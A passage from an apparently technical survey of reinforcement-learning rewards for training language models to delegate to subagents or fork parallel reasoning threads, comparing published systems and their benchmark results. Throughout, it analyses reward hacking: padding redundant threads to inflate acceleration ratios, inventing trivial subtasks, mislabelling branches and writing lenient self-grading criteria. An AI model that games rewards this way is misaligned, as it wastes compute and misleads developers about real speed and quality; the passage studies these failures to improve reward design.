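Rewarding a child for its own success couldn't encourage pointless delegation in the way that the count bonus allows. The child's reward changes the probability of the text that the child wrote, but the decision to launch the child is in the parent's text, which the parent's own reward governs. When λ is 0, that reward doesn't depend on the child's success, so a parent gains nothing directly by delegating a pointless subtask. The main crafting runs used this combination of dense rewards and no bonus, and their success shows that the model could learn to delegate on these puzzles without a bonus for doing so.

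A large number of easy subtasks could still distort training in another way, because the model would learn mostly from them. RAO limits this by giving each level of the tree the same total weight in training, however many subagents it contains. In a batch with 100 roots and 10,000 first-level children, each child counts for a hundredth as much as a root.

### From puzzles to real work

The argument against the count applies beyond crafting, wherever a model can invent subtasks that it almost always completes. This is possible in most kinds of work. A research agent could ask subagents to look up facts that it already knows, and a coding agent could ask them to confirm that a file exists. In the experiment, a small model with 4 billion parameters found such an exploit within 50 training steps.

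The evidence that the rate is safe is narrower, because it comes from a short run on puzzles where a program checked every subtask. The model could already delegate before training, and its prompt described delegating intermediate items as "highly recommended". A bonus matters most for models that rarely delegate, but the comparison didn't include any such model.

Oolong-Real is a harder case and the only main benchmark to use the rate bonus. A language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the subagents' work. A trained agent that could delegate scored 0.320 on average, compared with 0.203 for a single agent. Nearly all of its successful attempts used one layer of subagents, each reading a piece of the transcript, which is a sensible way to divide such a task. The agent did not build needlessly deep trees, although the limit of two layers left little room for them.

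The bonus didn't keep delegation steady, however. Between about steps 40 and 80, the root began printing the whole transcript into its own context, which ran out of space. It then went back to giving pieces of the transcript to subagents. Gandhi and colleagues report no run on Oolong-Real without the bonus, so its contribution to the higher score is unknown.

Judging subtasks is also less reliable outside a game. A program can check whether an item is in the inventory, but a judge reading a research report has to decide whether the search was thorough and the findings are true. If the judge is lenient, a subagent can get credit for a confident report on work it did poorly. The bonus would then reward the parent for a success rate that overstates how well the subtasks were done.

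### A reward for how the task is divided

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, retrained RAO with three random seeds and the same 4-billion-parameter base model. RAO solved 68.9 percent of the TextCraft-Synth puzzles, while a single agent trained with GRPO solved 29.0 percent. This independently supports the claim that training a model to delegate improves performance on these puzzles. They didn't repeat the comparison between the count and the rate, and their version of RAO rewarded each subagent's success without a delegation bonus.

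They criticise success rewards for being "silent about decomposition", because a high success rate is no evidence that the subtasks were worth creating. As a remedy they propose a leaf-coverage reward for each hand-off:

hand-off reward = root outcome × (leaves under this hand-off ÷ leaves in the whole tree)

If a successful attempt produces a tree with ten leaves, a hand-off whose subtree contains six of them earns 0.6, and one whose subtree contains a single leaf earns 0.1. If the root fails, every hand-off earns 0. Starting more subagents doesn't help, since each additional leaf reduces the share of every hand-off whose subtree doesn't contain it.

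However, the formula measures the shape of the tree, not the amount of useful work in each part. If the root starts just one subagent, gives it a trivial subtask and does the real work itself, that subagent is the only leaf, so its subtask covers the whole tree and earns the highest possible reward, 1. Lyu and colleagues intend trivial subtasks to score near zero, but this happens only when the tree contains many other leaves.

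Adding this reward to RAO left average success on TextCraft-Synth at 68.9 percent. Success rose from 89 to 96 percent on medium puzzles but fell from 70 to 61 percent on hard ones. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the team kept the total number of updates fixed and used a quarter of them for the new reward, leaving fewer for learning to solve the puzzles.

The reward did better as part of Lyu and colleagues' full method, SERA, on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which agents share tools and ingredients and often have to wait for one another. It raised average success there from 60.3 to 65.1 percent, with most of the gain on the hardest tasks. On TextCraft-Synth, the reward lowered the full method's score by half a point. They conclude that the reward helps when subtasks depend on one another. They don't measure how many trivial hand-offs the model made, so the gain in success isn't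 evidence that the reward reduced them.

Their work also indicates how much computation it takes to score every subtask. On TextWorld-Sync, no program can check the subtasks the model invents, so training RAO took about 148,000 calls to an external judge, which processed 634 million tokens. SERA cut this to about 36,000 calls by having the parent write a weighted list of success criteria before the child starts. The model then scores the child against this list.

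A model that grades its own subagents could cheat by writing lenient criteria and giving high marks. Fixing the criteria in advance stops the model from adjusting them to fit a subagent's output. To discourage lenient criteria, Lyu and colleagues also train criteria-writing separately. They run several attempts at the same subtask, get a verdict on each from a program or the external judge, and reward criteria that rank the successes above the failures. Criteria that give every attempt full marks therefore score poorly.

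## Rewarding a shorter critical path

Bonuses for spawning subagents and for finished subtasks both reward activity that the trainer hopes will save time. A third approach is to reward the time saved. The orchestrator should then gain nothing by starting a subagent that duplicates another's work.

A training run doesn't record how long the model would have taken alone, so some trainers estimate this serial time by adding up everything that all the instances wrote during the attempt. The estimate is right only if the model would have written the same text alone. Redundant work inflates it, just as it inflates the speedup that Wu and colleagues report.

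### Parallel threads and subagents

Most of the evidence comes from models that fork their own reasoning, such as ThreadWeaver, Parason, Parallel-R1 and Native Parallel Reasoner. Such a model works through a mathematics problem by writing a long chain of thought. At some point it writes a marker to open a parallel block, then lists two or more lines of reasoning to pursue. The software generates these in parallel threads, joins their text, and lets the model continue from there.

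A ThreadWeaver thread sees everything the model wrote before the fork, while a subagent sees only a short brief. The thread only reasons and has no tools. When it ends, its whole text goes back into the main context, so forking saves time but not context space.

Speed is therefore the main benefit of threads, and a reward for speed covers most of what developers want from them. This is less true of subagents, which also give a model more room for context. A reward for speed could have taught Gandhi and colleagues' model not to delegate on the crafting puzzles with a tight context limit, where subagents made it slower but far more successful.

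Time is also easier to measure with threads than with tool-using subagents. Researchers measure the critical path in tokens, which each take about the same time to generate, while a subagent's steps vary in duration.

### ThreadWeaver's acceleration bonus

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, to fork threads. They released the work in December 2025 and published it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The model first learned the format from 959 correct solutions that GPT-5 had rewritten into parallel form, and then from 17,491 of its own correct attempts. Reinforcement learning followed, for 350 steps with eight attempts at each problem, under this reward:

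R = 1 + min(ρ · η, 0.2) if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

η = 1 − (longest path ÷ total tokens)

Here η is the acceleration ratio, and ρ is a scaling factor of 0.5. A serial attempt has an η of 0 and earns no bonus. The bonus reaches its cap when η is 0.4, meaning the longest path is 60 percent of the total.

A model could exploit the ratio by adding redundant threads. Suppose a correct attempt contains 6,000 tokens of serial reasoning and two parallel threads of 2,000 tokens each. Its longest path is 8,000 tokens and its total is 10,000, so η is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1. If the model adds two more 2,000-token threads that repeat the same reasoning, the longest path stays at 8,000 tokens and the total rises to 14,000. This raises η to 0.43 and the bonus to 0.2, but the answer arrives no sooner.

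An attempt can even earn a larger bonus while taking longer. With 7,000 serial tokens and four threads of 3,000 tokens each, the longest path grows to 10,000 tokens and the total to 19,000. This attempt takes 25 percent longer than the original and earns twice the bonus.

The cap limits the reward from such padding, and a wrong answer earns nothing, so any correct attempt outscores any wrong one. The bonus for successful subtasks that Gandhi and colleagues tested had no such protection. Under the capped reward, a model can still raise its average score by trading some accuracy for speed. If it answers 80 percent of problems correctly without forking, it earns 0.8 on average, but if it answers 70 percent correctly with the full bonus, it earns 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84.

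Lian and colleagues considered penalising the length of the longest path instead, which would not reward padding. They decided against it because token counts have no natural scale relative to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, whereas the ratio always lies between 0 and 1. A badly scaled penalty would discourage long reasoning on problems that need it.

### What ThreadWeaver saved

ThreadWeaver was roughly as accurate as a serial version of the same model that Lian and colleagues trained on the same problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 71.9 percent accuracy, compared with 72.2 percent for the serial version. Its longest path was shorter, averaging 13,200 tokens compared with 15,100. It was also faster on a set of 50 problems, averaging 142 seconds with four graphics processors sharing the threads, while the serial version averaged 162 seconds. These results compare two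 whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the effect of the bonus.

The benchmark results also show that the ratio of total tokens to longest path can be a poor predictor of time saved. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, the ratio was 1.18, but ThreadWeaver's path was only 1.03 times shorter than the serial model's. On Minerva Math, the ratio was 1.14, the lowest of the six benchmarks, yet the path was 1.53 times shorter, the largest gain. The parallel model wrote less there, about 8,400 tokens in total compared with the serial model's 10,600. Lian and colleagues conclude that the ratio is "not a complete efficiency metric" and recommend comparing each parallel model with a serial one. Their training bonus still depends on the ratio, since η is one minus its inverse.

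In an appendix, the researchers discuss the risk that a model might hack the reward by starting many redundant branches to collect the bonus. They saw no clear evidence of this and give three reasons. Supervised training on good solutions had already taught the model to divide problems sensibly, a limit of 40,000 total tokens per attempt discouraged excessive branching, and the capped bonus was small enough for correctness to dominate the reward.

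The token limit is the weakest of these guards. ThreadWeaver's attempts at AIME24, another set of competition problems, average 21,100 total tokens, so a typical attempt could use almost twice as many tokens before reaching the limit. The limit rules out the appendix's example of a model that lists thousands of trivial cases, but it still allows a few redundant threads.

Lian and colleagues publish one example of such redundancy, in which the model had to find how many zeros 42 factorial ends with. The model opened one thread to calculate the answer and another to check the method on smaller numbers, but both threads did both jobs. The researchers treat this as a failure to follow the thread's instructions and don't attribute it to the reward. During training, an attempt like this would still have earned a bonus, because the answer was right and the duplicated text raised η.

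### What happened when training divided by the standard deviation

An ablation, which changes one part of a method, gives stronger evidence. ThreadWeaver's final version only subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Lian and colleagues also trained a version with standard GRPO, which then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table compares both versions with the serial model on AIME24. The last column is calculated from the published averages, so it only approximates the average η of individual attempts.

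| Version | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path | η (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial model | 78.3% | 19,400 | 19,400 | 0 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 | 0.38 |
| Average subtracted only | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 | 0.20 |

The version that divided by the standard deviation had almost twice the acceleration ratio of the final version, but its accuracy was 5.1 points lower and its longest path was longer than the final version's. Compared with the serial model, the version that divided by the standard deviation generated about 55 percent more tokens and shortened the path by about 4 percent, while the final version generated 9 percent more tokens and shortened it by 13 percent.

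The supervised training, the token limit and the cap were presumably the same in both versions, since this was an ablation. If so, they did not stop the model from raising the ratio by writing more. Nobody has published a count of how many of the extra tokens repeated earlier work, so the model may have been checking its answers more often. But one would expect a higher ratio with a longer path from a model that had learned to maximise the ratio. Lian and colleagues say that dividing by the standard deviation leads the model to optimise acceleration at the expense of correctness, though they don't discuss this run in their appendix on reward hacking.

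### Why a small bonus stops being small

The explanation is the same as for the earlier example of a 0.1 bonus for starting a subagent. When every attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards lets even a tiny bonus determine which attempts are reinforced. The table applies ThreadWeaver's formula to four correct attempts at one problem.

| Attempt | η | Reward | Advantage, divided by standard deviation | Advantage, average subtracted only |
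|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.05 | −1.41 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.15 | +1.41 | +0.05 |

The division widens the gap between the most and the least parallel attempt from 0.1 to 2.83. If attempt 2 had been wrong and earned 0, the standard deviation would have been much larger, and the gap between the same two attempts would have been only 0.21. The preference for parallelism is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves reliably.

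A little algebra shows why lowering the weight of a bonus barely weakens it in such a group. As long as all the attempts stay below the cap, the scaling factor ρ cancels, and each advantage is

(ρη − average of ρη) ÷ standard deviation of ρη = (η − average η) ÷ standard deviation of η

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a different extra reward, in a method that trains a model on its own majority answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with two attempts per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

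The cap does not cancel out. Like the threshold in ParaManager's breadth bonus, it ends the pressure towards more parallelism once every attempt has reached it, at an η of about 0.4. The version that divided by the standard deviation ended at an η of about 0.38. The comparison is rough because 0.38 is an average over test problems, while the cap applied to single attempts in training, but it fits the explanation well.

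Once a model is good, every attempt in a group often succeeds. If a model solved every problem with 80 percent probability, all eight attempts would succeed in about 17 percent of groups. The share is higher for the same average accuracy when problems vary in difficulty, as real ones do.

The division does much less harm when the reward contains only the outcome. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division made little difference in mathematics training where each answer earned either 0 or 1, but hurt when rewards were graded and noisy, because it magnified tiny differences between attempts. An acceleration bonus makes a 0-or-1 reward more like a graded, noisy one, since two correct attempts almost never have exactly the same η.

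Simply dropping the division can also stop training from improving one of the rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Standard GRPO produced the right format 76 percent of the time. Without the division, training failed to raise the format reward at all, and the models produced the right format 0 percent of the time on average over five runs. The paper's own method normalises each reward separately before combining them, and it reached 81 percent.

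ThreadWeaver could use a weak bonus because supervised training had already taught the model to fork. The solutions in its second stage of supervised training had an average ratio of total tokens to longest path of 1.22, and the finished model's ratio was between 1.14 and 1.25 on the six benchmarks. The problems differ, but the similar ratios suggest that the bonus changed the amount of parallelism very little. An orchestrator that rarely spawned subagents would need a stronger bonus that the outcome reward did not drown out.

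### A concurrency bonus that wrong answers can earn

ThreadWeaver gives its bonus only for correct answers, which also matters in groups where every attempt fails. Without this condition, the bonus alone would determine which failed attempts training reinforces.

AsyncThink, a system from Microsoft Research, has no such condition. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Agentic Organization*, trained a model to act as both an organizer and its workers. The organizer hands sub-questions to the workers and keeps reasoning about the problem while they run. Each worker receives only its sub-question and some general instructions, so a worker resembles a subagent more closely than a ThreadWeaver thread does, though the worker has no tools.

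The concurrency bonus rises with the average number of instances active at once, as a share of the number allowed, until that share reaches a threshold, and then stays flat. Chi and colleagues set the threshold to prevent the model from "hacking thinking concurrency", which they note is usually easier than finding the right answer. An attempt with a formatting error receives a fixed penalty, but any other wrong attempt can receive the full bonus.

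This can be exploited on hard problems, because a model that can't find the answer can still learn to keep its workers busy. Standard GRPO would make the problem worse, because it normalizes rewards within each group and so magnifies small differences in concurrency. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the weight of an extra reward for each step cancels out in groups where every attempt fails, just as ρ cancels where every attempt succeeds. In its experiments, agents trained with such a reward collapsed into behaviour that served the extra reward, while agents trained without it did not.

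AsyncThink shows no sign of this damage. Chi and colleagues trained the model with and without the concurrency bonus. One task asked for four different ways to reach a target number by arithmetic. With the bonus, the model found all four in 89.0 percent of cases, compared with 85.3 percent without it, and its critical path fell from 6,251 to 4,525 tokens. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 73.3 percent with the bonus and 71.3 percent without it, and the critical path fell from 1,933 to 1,460 tokens. This is good evidence that rewarding concurrency can produce a real speedup, because the critical path itself became about a quarter shorter on both tasks.

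Chi and colleagues also tried giving the organizer an extra reward for starting a new worker after it had merged an earlier worker's result, hoping it would build on what it had learned. Training became unstable, and the organizer sometimes settled into a fixed routine of starting one worker, waiting, and starting the next. It was still delegating, but almost nothing ran at the same time. This routine contains many of the rewarded events, which may explain why the model learned it.

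### Parason's subtasks and trials

Lian and colleagues judged that a penalty on the length of the critical path would be hard to scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried one in *Parason*, a system released in August 2026. They built on ThreadWeaver's training examples and the same 8-billion-parameter model. Parason also distinguishes two kinds of parallel branch.

Subtask branches divide a problem into parts that are all necessary. A geometry problem might need two distances, which the model can compute in parallel and then combine. Trial branches pursue competing ideas when the model doesn't know which will work. In a puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, one branch may try 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 and get 21, while another tries 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 and succeeds. Parason returns the text of every branch, including the failed ones, to the main chain of thought.

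Removing a good subtask branch leaves the answer incomplete, but a failed trial may have been a reasonable use of tokens even though the final answer doesn't use it. A rule that treated every unused branch as waste would count most searching as waste. Trials are also common. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning steps of nine models on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Trials made up between 51 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 76 percent (GPT-5.5) of the steps that could run in parallel. The labels for commercial models are less certain because the researchers could see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

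In practice, the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. In Parason's worked example of the 24 puzzle, the model labels three branches as subtasks: making 24 by multiplying by 6, trying division, and looking for simpler alternatives. Only the division branch finds the answer, so the branches are more like trials than necessary parts.

Parason's reward is −1 for a wrong answer. For a correct one it is

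R = 1 + 2 × [ −α · z(T) + β_subtask · z(S) + β_trial · z(V) + min(ρη, cap) ]

T is the length of the longest path in tokens, S is the share of all tokens that lie in subtask branches, and V is the share in trial branches. The function z(·) subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which puts a path of 15,000 tokens and a share of 0.4 on the same scale. With β_subtask at 0.05, a subtask share one standard deviation above average raises the reward for a correct attempt by 0.1. With α at 0.1, a path one standard deviation longer than average lowers the reward by 0.2. The last term is a capped bonus like ThreadWeaver's.

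Two features of the formula leave it open to reward hacking. First, the model labels each branch as a subtask or a trial, and the formula includes no check on those labels, so relabelling a branch could raise one of the shares without any change in the reasoning. Second, the shares have no cap below 100 percent, and because z measures distance from the average, the incentive to raise them further doesn't fade as all the attempts become more parallel. Counting successful subagents has the same problem.

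### A higher ratio and a longer path

Zhang and colleagues trained Parason with several weights, with and without the latency penalty α. The table gives averages over AIME24, AIME25 and Math500, a set of 500 problems. Parallel use is the share of attempts that contain at least one parallel block. Zhang and colleagues define the "acceleration ratio" as total tokens divided by longest path, which is not the same as η. The total tokens column is the average ratio multiplied by the average longest path, so it is only approximate.

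| Training | Parallel use | Longest path | Total ÷ longest | Total tokens (calculated) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.3% | 14,100 | 1.27 | 18,000 | 78.3% |
| Subtask weight 0.025 | 70.1% | 14,900 | 1.48 | 22,000 | 79.5% |
| Subtask weight 0.05 | 79.3% | 16,600 | 1.75 | 29,000 | 80.3% |
| Subtask weight 0.1 | 89.6% | 15,400 | 1.73 | 27,000 | 80.1% |
| Subtask weight 0.025, latency penalty | 53.7% | 13,400 | 1.34 | 18,000 | 79.0% |
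| Subtask weight 0.05, latency penalty | 81.3% | 13,200 | 1.60 | 21,000 | 78.0% |
| Subtask weight 0.1, latency penalty | 96.5% | 14,300 | 1.74 | 25,000 | 78.0% |

With a subtask weight of 0.05 and no latency penalty, the longest path is 18 percent longer than with supervised training alone, so the answer arrives later. The ratio still rises from 1.27 to 1.75, which could be mistaken for a large gain in speed. It rises because total tokens grow by about 60 percent, mostly outside the longest path.

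In all six runs without a latency penalty, both the ratio and the longest path ended above the supervised model's. Three of these runs raised the weight on subtasks and three raised the weight on trials. The longest path averaged about 15,600 tokens under either kind of reward. These averages don't support the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw between subtask rewards as a way to reduce latency and trial rewards as a way to improve accuracy.

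Zhang and colleagues do not call any of this reward hacking, and their case is reasonable. Accuracy rose by 2 points, which padding alone would not explain. They also tested the models with a fixed limit on the longest path. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the supervised model solved 41.8 percent of the AIME24 problems and the model with a subtask weight of 0.05 solved 60.0 percent. With a limit of 24,576 tokens, the scores were 70.2 and 74.8 percent. The extra branches evidently contain useful reasoning, since they help most when the limit is tight.

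Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as an average acceleration of about 1.7 times, but the figures don't justify reading the ratio as a speedup, because it compares each attempt with a serial attempt that would write all the same tokens. Their timings seem to make the same comparison. On the 13 easiest AIME24 problems, parallel execution took 188 seconds and sequential execution took 304. Dividing the average of 21,300 generated tokens by 304 seconds gives about 70 tokens a second, close to the 66 that the parallel run achieved along its longest path. The sequential time therefore looks like the time needed to write every branch one after another. A model that had learned to reason serially would probably write fewer tokens, and its time is the one that matters to a user choosing between serial and parallel reasoning.

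### Penalising the path itself

A penalty on the longest path does not reward padding. A redundant thread that is shorter than the longest one does not change the penalty, and one that lengthens the path increases it. Moonshot's limit on critical steps has a similar effect, though it is a constraint on the episode rather than a term in the reward.

In Parason, adding the penalty with α at 0.1 shortened the longest path, as intended, at all three subtask weights and all three trial weights. At a subtask weight of 0.05, it cut the path from 16,600 to 13,200 tokens and the calculated total from about 29,000 to 21,000. Accuracy also fell in all six cases, by between 0.1 and 2.3 points. The best compromise was the penalty with a trial weight of 0.025, which gave a path of 13,200 tokens and 79.4 percent accuracy, both better than the supervised model's.

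The penalty did not fully fix the problem, because Parason's reward still included terms for parallel shares and the ratio. With the largest subtask weight and the penalty, the model used about 40 percent more total tokens than the supervised model, its longest path was slightly longer, and its accuracy was slightly lower. Its ratio was still 1.74, almost the highest in the comparison, so a developer who watched only the ratio would have counted this run among the best.

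With a small subtask weight, the penalty instead reduced the share of attempts that used any parallel block to 53.7 percent, from 70.1 percent without the penalty and 69.3 percent after supervised training alone. This is a mild move towards serial collapse. Some of the fall may be good judgement, because the model must write an outline of the threads before they start, and on a problem that doesn't divide well, a serial attempt may have the shorter path. Accuracy was 0.7 points above the supervised model's and the path was shorter, so forking less often doesn't seem to have hurt performance. But a time penalty also discourages clumsy early attempts to fork, and a model that hadn't already learned how might give up on parallel work.

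One score for the whole attempt also gives the same penalty to every branch, including those that had no influence on the running time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a finer rule for systems in which an orchestrator arranges many model calls. Each call receives a share of the time penalty equal to

w = length of the longest path through this call ÷ length of the critical path

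A call on the critical path has a weight of 1, so it takes the full penalty. If the critical path lasts 100 seconds, a call takes 95 percent of the penalty when the longest path through it lasts 95 seconds, and 20 percent when that path lasts 20 seconds. Training then concentrates on the calls that delay the answer.

This rule improves the signal about speed but does little to measure waste. A short, needless subagent that runs beside a long one receives almost no penalty, however many tokens it uses. Two subagents that duplicate the longest branch each receive the full penalty, even though removing either one alone would save no time. To discourage duplicated work, a reward has to include a penalty for total work, as ParaManager's efficiency term does, or a test of what each subagent contributed.

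## Rewarding only the final result

An orchestrator can earn each of the bonuses described so far by doing needless work, so some researchers give no bonus and reward only the final answer. Starting useless subagents then earns nothing. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give every agent in a team the same credit, based on how well the team's answer matches a known one, to avoid "complex credit assignment that may lead to reward hacking".

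An outcome reward doesn't directly reward good delegation, so developers have to use other methods to keep the model delegating. They train it on worked examples first, discard attempts that don't follow a parallel format, or choose tasks that one agent can hardly finish alone. The main objection is that the model will stop delegating anyway. Moonshot, which named this failure "serial collapse", published no training run without a bonus for delegating, so the available evidence comes from much smaller models.

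### Adaptive Parallel Reasoning

In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, the numbers 1, 4, 6 and 8 can make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). The model can start child threads while it searches for a solution. Each child receives only a message from its parent and returns only a short message, so it works much like a subagent without tools.

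A new model hasn't learned to start child threads, so Pan and colleagues first trained theirs on 500,000 puzzles that a conventional search program had worked through, handing some branches of each search to child threads. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 83.4 percent, and the average number of child threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2, although the reward didn't depend on the number of threads.

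The probable reason is the model's 4,096-token context window. A serial search has to fit into that window, while each child has its own, so starting more children lets the model search more and answer correctly more often. A serial model gained only 2.7 points from the same kind of training and reached 60.0 percent.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had made the model search better. They had labelled their training examples with the number of child threads, so they could ask the model for a particular number. When they asked for ten, the maximum, accuracy was 83.2 percent before reinforcement learning and 83.3 percent after. They conclude that reinforcement learning taught the model to search more but hardly improved how well it searched.

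This result favours outcome rewards because the model had been delegating too little and corrected this without a bonus. But it is a weak test of serial collapse, because the model was already starting about six children per puzzle. Pan and colleagues did not try training without the worked examples and leave that to future work.

### A filter in place of a bonus

*Native Parallel Reasoner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; released December 2025) relies on a format filter. Its 4-billion-parameter model solves mathematics problems in blocks. Each block lists one or more plans, follows each plan in its own thread, and ends with a summary that combines the results.

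The model learns this format in three stages. In the first, an attempt that breaks the format loses up to 2 points, while one in the right format earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. A correct answer in a badly broken format can therefore score below a wrong answer in the right format. In the second, the team uses only the correct, well-formed attempts as examples for supervised training. In the third, the software removes malformed attempts before training, and the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

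Only the last stage rewards accuracy alone. The filter replaces a bonus at that point because it discards attempts that abandon the format, so training can't reinforce them. Unlike a bonus that grows with the number of threads, the filter only passes or fails an attempt, so a model gains nothing by opening ten blocks where one would do.

The filter can't detect whether the threads divide the work, though. The team's example of the format includes a block with a single plan and a single thread, which is serial reasoning with parallel markers around it. A model that wrote only such blocks might still pass the filter.

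On all eight benchmarks, 100 percent of the solutions from the paper's model used parallel reasoning, compared with 46 to 76 percent for Multiverse-32B, an earlier model that learned to fork from examples without reinforcement learning. The team concludes that its model shows no pseudo-parallel behaviour, but it counts solutions that "exhibit" parallel reasoning without stating how many plans a block must contain. The 100 percent rate also doesn't show that the model can distinguish problems that divide from those that don't.

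The speed results have a similar weakness. The team reports that its model is up to 4.6 times faster than a serial one in tokens per second, but redundant threads also raise that figure because they produce more tokens in the same time. The accuracy results are more convincing. The model averaged 65.0 percent across the eight benchmarks, compared with 62.0 percent for a model the team trained to reason serially and 63.7 percent for the original model.

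The staged training was necessary because imposing the format on the original model cut its accuracy on AIME25 from 47.5 to 17.5 percent. Training from that point with a reward for accuracy alone, and no filter, would have favored dropping the format.

### How often Parallel-R1 branched

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test the objection most directly in *Parallel-R1*. They expected that a model rewarded only for accuracy might forget how to reason in parallel, and that one rewarded for parallel reasoning might use it where it isn't needed.

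Zheng and colleagues began with an open model of 4 billion parameters and trained it on about 7,000 school-level mathematics problems with solutions written in parallel threads. They chose easy problems because the stronger model that wrote the solutions produced the right format for 83.7 percent of them and for none of the competition-level problems. After this training, 95.6 percent of the 4-billion-parameter model's solutions contained a parallel block. They then trained it on harder mathematics by reinforcement learning, with several different rewards.

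They also built two versions of the model. In Seen, threads can influence one another, while in Unseen, each thread is isolated from the others until they finish. The table shows how often each model branched and how accurate it was. The last column averages AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and a broader set called MATH. The average for the parallel reward is calculated from the four published scores.

| Model and reward | Solutions that branch | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
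|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, supervised training only | 95.6% | 8.5% | 5.2% | 31.7% |
| Unseen, accuracy only | 13.6% | 18.3% | 17.7% | 47.1% |
| Unseen, alternating rewards | 63.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% | 46.8% |
| Unseen, parallel reward | 80.3% | 15.2% | 17.7% | 43.5% |
| Seen, accuracy only after an earlier stage | 27.3% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 48.9% |
| Serial model, accuracy only | 0% | 18.5% | 14.8% | 45.1% |

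The alternating version used the accuracy reward for 80 percent of the training steps. In the other 20 percent, a correct answer scored 1.2 with a parallel block and 1.0 without one, and a wrong answer scored −1. The Seen version first had an extra training stage on easy problems, where it earned a point only if its answer was correct and contained a parallel block. It then trained on the harder problems for accuracy alone.

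Lian and colleagues compare ThreadWeaver with three of these models on AIME24. Based on the rewards described in the original paper, the three are Unseen with the accuracy reward, which branches in 13.6 percent of attempts, Unseen with alternating rewards, at 63.0 percent, and Seen, at 27.3 percent. The two Unseen models differ only in reward, but Seen also differs in how its threads work and in its earlier stage, so its higher accuracy can't be attributed to its reward.

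The share of problems on which the model branched fell from 95.6 to 13.6 percent in 300 training steps, which is the best published evidence that parallel reasoning largely disappears without a bonus for it. Lack of practice doesn't explain the drop, since the model started out branching on almost every problem. That high starting rate came from imitating examples that all contained parallel blocks, so it isn't a sensible target for how often the model should branch.

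Branching seems to have done little for accuracy. The model with alternating rewards branched more than four times as often as the model with the accuracy reward, but their average scores differ by only 0.3 points. The AIME24 results alone are misleading. Accuracy there falls steadily as branching rises, but AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a two-point gap is less than one problem. On AIME25, the model with alternating rewards is the best of the three Unseen models trained by reinforcement learning.

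Directly rewarding parallel blocks did more damage, lowering accuracy on AMC23 to 59.4 percent, from 69.7 with the accuracy reward. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model under this reward prioritizes the form of its reasoning over its correctness.

The alternating version also shows that a small bonus can have a large effect under GRPO. The extra 0.2 applied in only one training step out of five, yet branching ended at 63.0 percent instead of 13.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues used standard GRPO, so in groups where every answer was correct, the 0.2 alone determined which attempts training reinforced.

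### From exploring to checking

The share of solutions that branch doesn't show what the model uses the branches for. Zheng and colleagues measured where each parallel block began, as a fraction of the solution's length, and found that blocks began steadily later as training went on. Early in training, the model used threads to explore possible solutions. Later, it tended to work out an answer serially and then open threads to check it.

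The paper attributes the shift to the reward. A weak model gains by exploring several routes because one of them may succeed. Once the model can usually find the answer on its own, early exploration is more likely to introduce a mistake, while a final check carries little risk. The measured shift is clear, but the account of what the threads were doing is based mainly on two example solutions, one from early in training and one from late.

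Late checking can only lengthen the critical path, because the model has already written a complete solution before the threads open. The check may therefore have slowed some of the 13.6 percent of solutions that still branched, even if it made them more reliable.

Zheng and colleagues also tested parallel reasoning as a temporary training aid. They trained with alternating rewards for 200 steps and then switched to rewarding accuracy alone. Branching declined after the switch, while accuracy on AIME25 kept rising to a peak of 25.6 percent, above that of the model trained serially. The peak somewhat overstates the method's performance because it is the best point on a curve measured on the benchmark itself.

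This is the nearest published equivalent to Moonshot's annealing, and it fits Zhang's warning that delegation may fade as the bonus does. The bonus seems to have helped the model find better ways to solve problems, after which it needed the parallel threads less. That is a good outcome for a developer who wants accuracy, but one who wants speed would have lost most of what the bonus was meant to produce.

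### WideSeek-R1 and its subagents

Threads that fork within one chain of reasoning offer little beyond speed, so an outcome reward does little to preserve them. Subagents that search the web offer more. WideSeek-R1 fills tables with facts about many items, such as the founding year, area and island of every national park in New Zealand. The tables in its training set typically have about 30 rows and 6 columns. A single 4-billion-parameter model serves as both the orchestrator and the subagents.

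The orchestrator's only tool is the command that starts subagents. It can start up to ten at a time, over at most ten turns. It can't search or read web pages itself, so serial collapse in the strict sense, where the orchestrator does the research alone, is impossible. Without subagents, it could only answer from memory. The prompt also includes examples of how to split a question into independent parts.

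The reward for an attempt in a valid format is

R = item F1 + 0.1 for correct table format + 0.05 for using a browsing tool − up to 0.1 for excessive length

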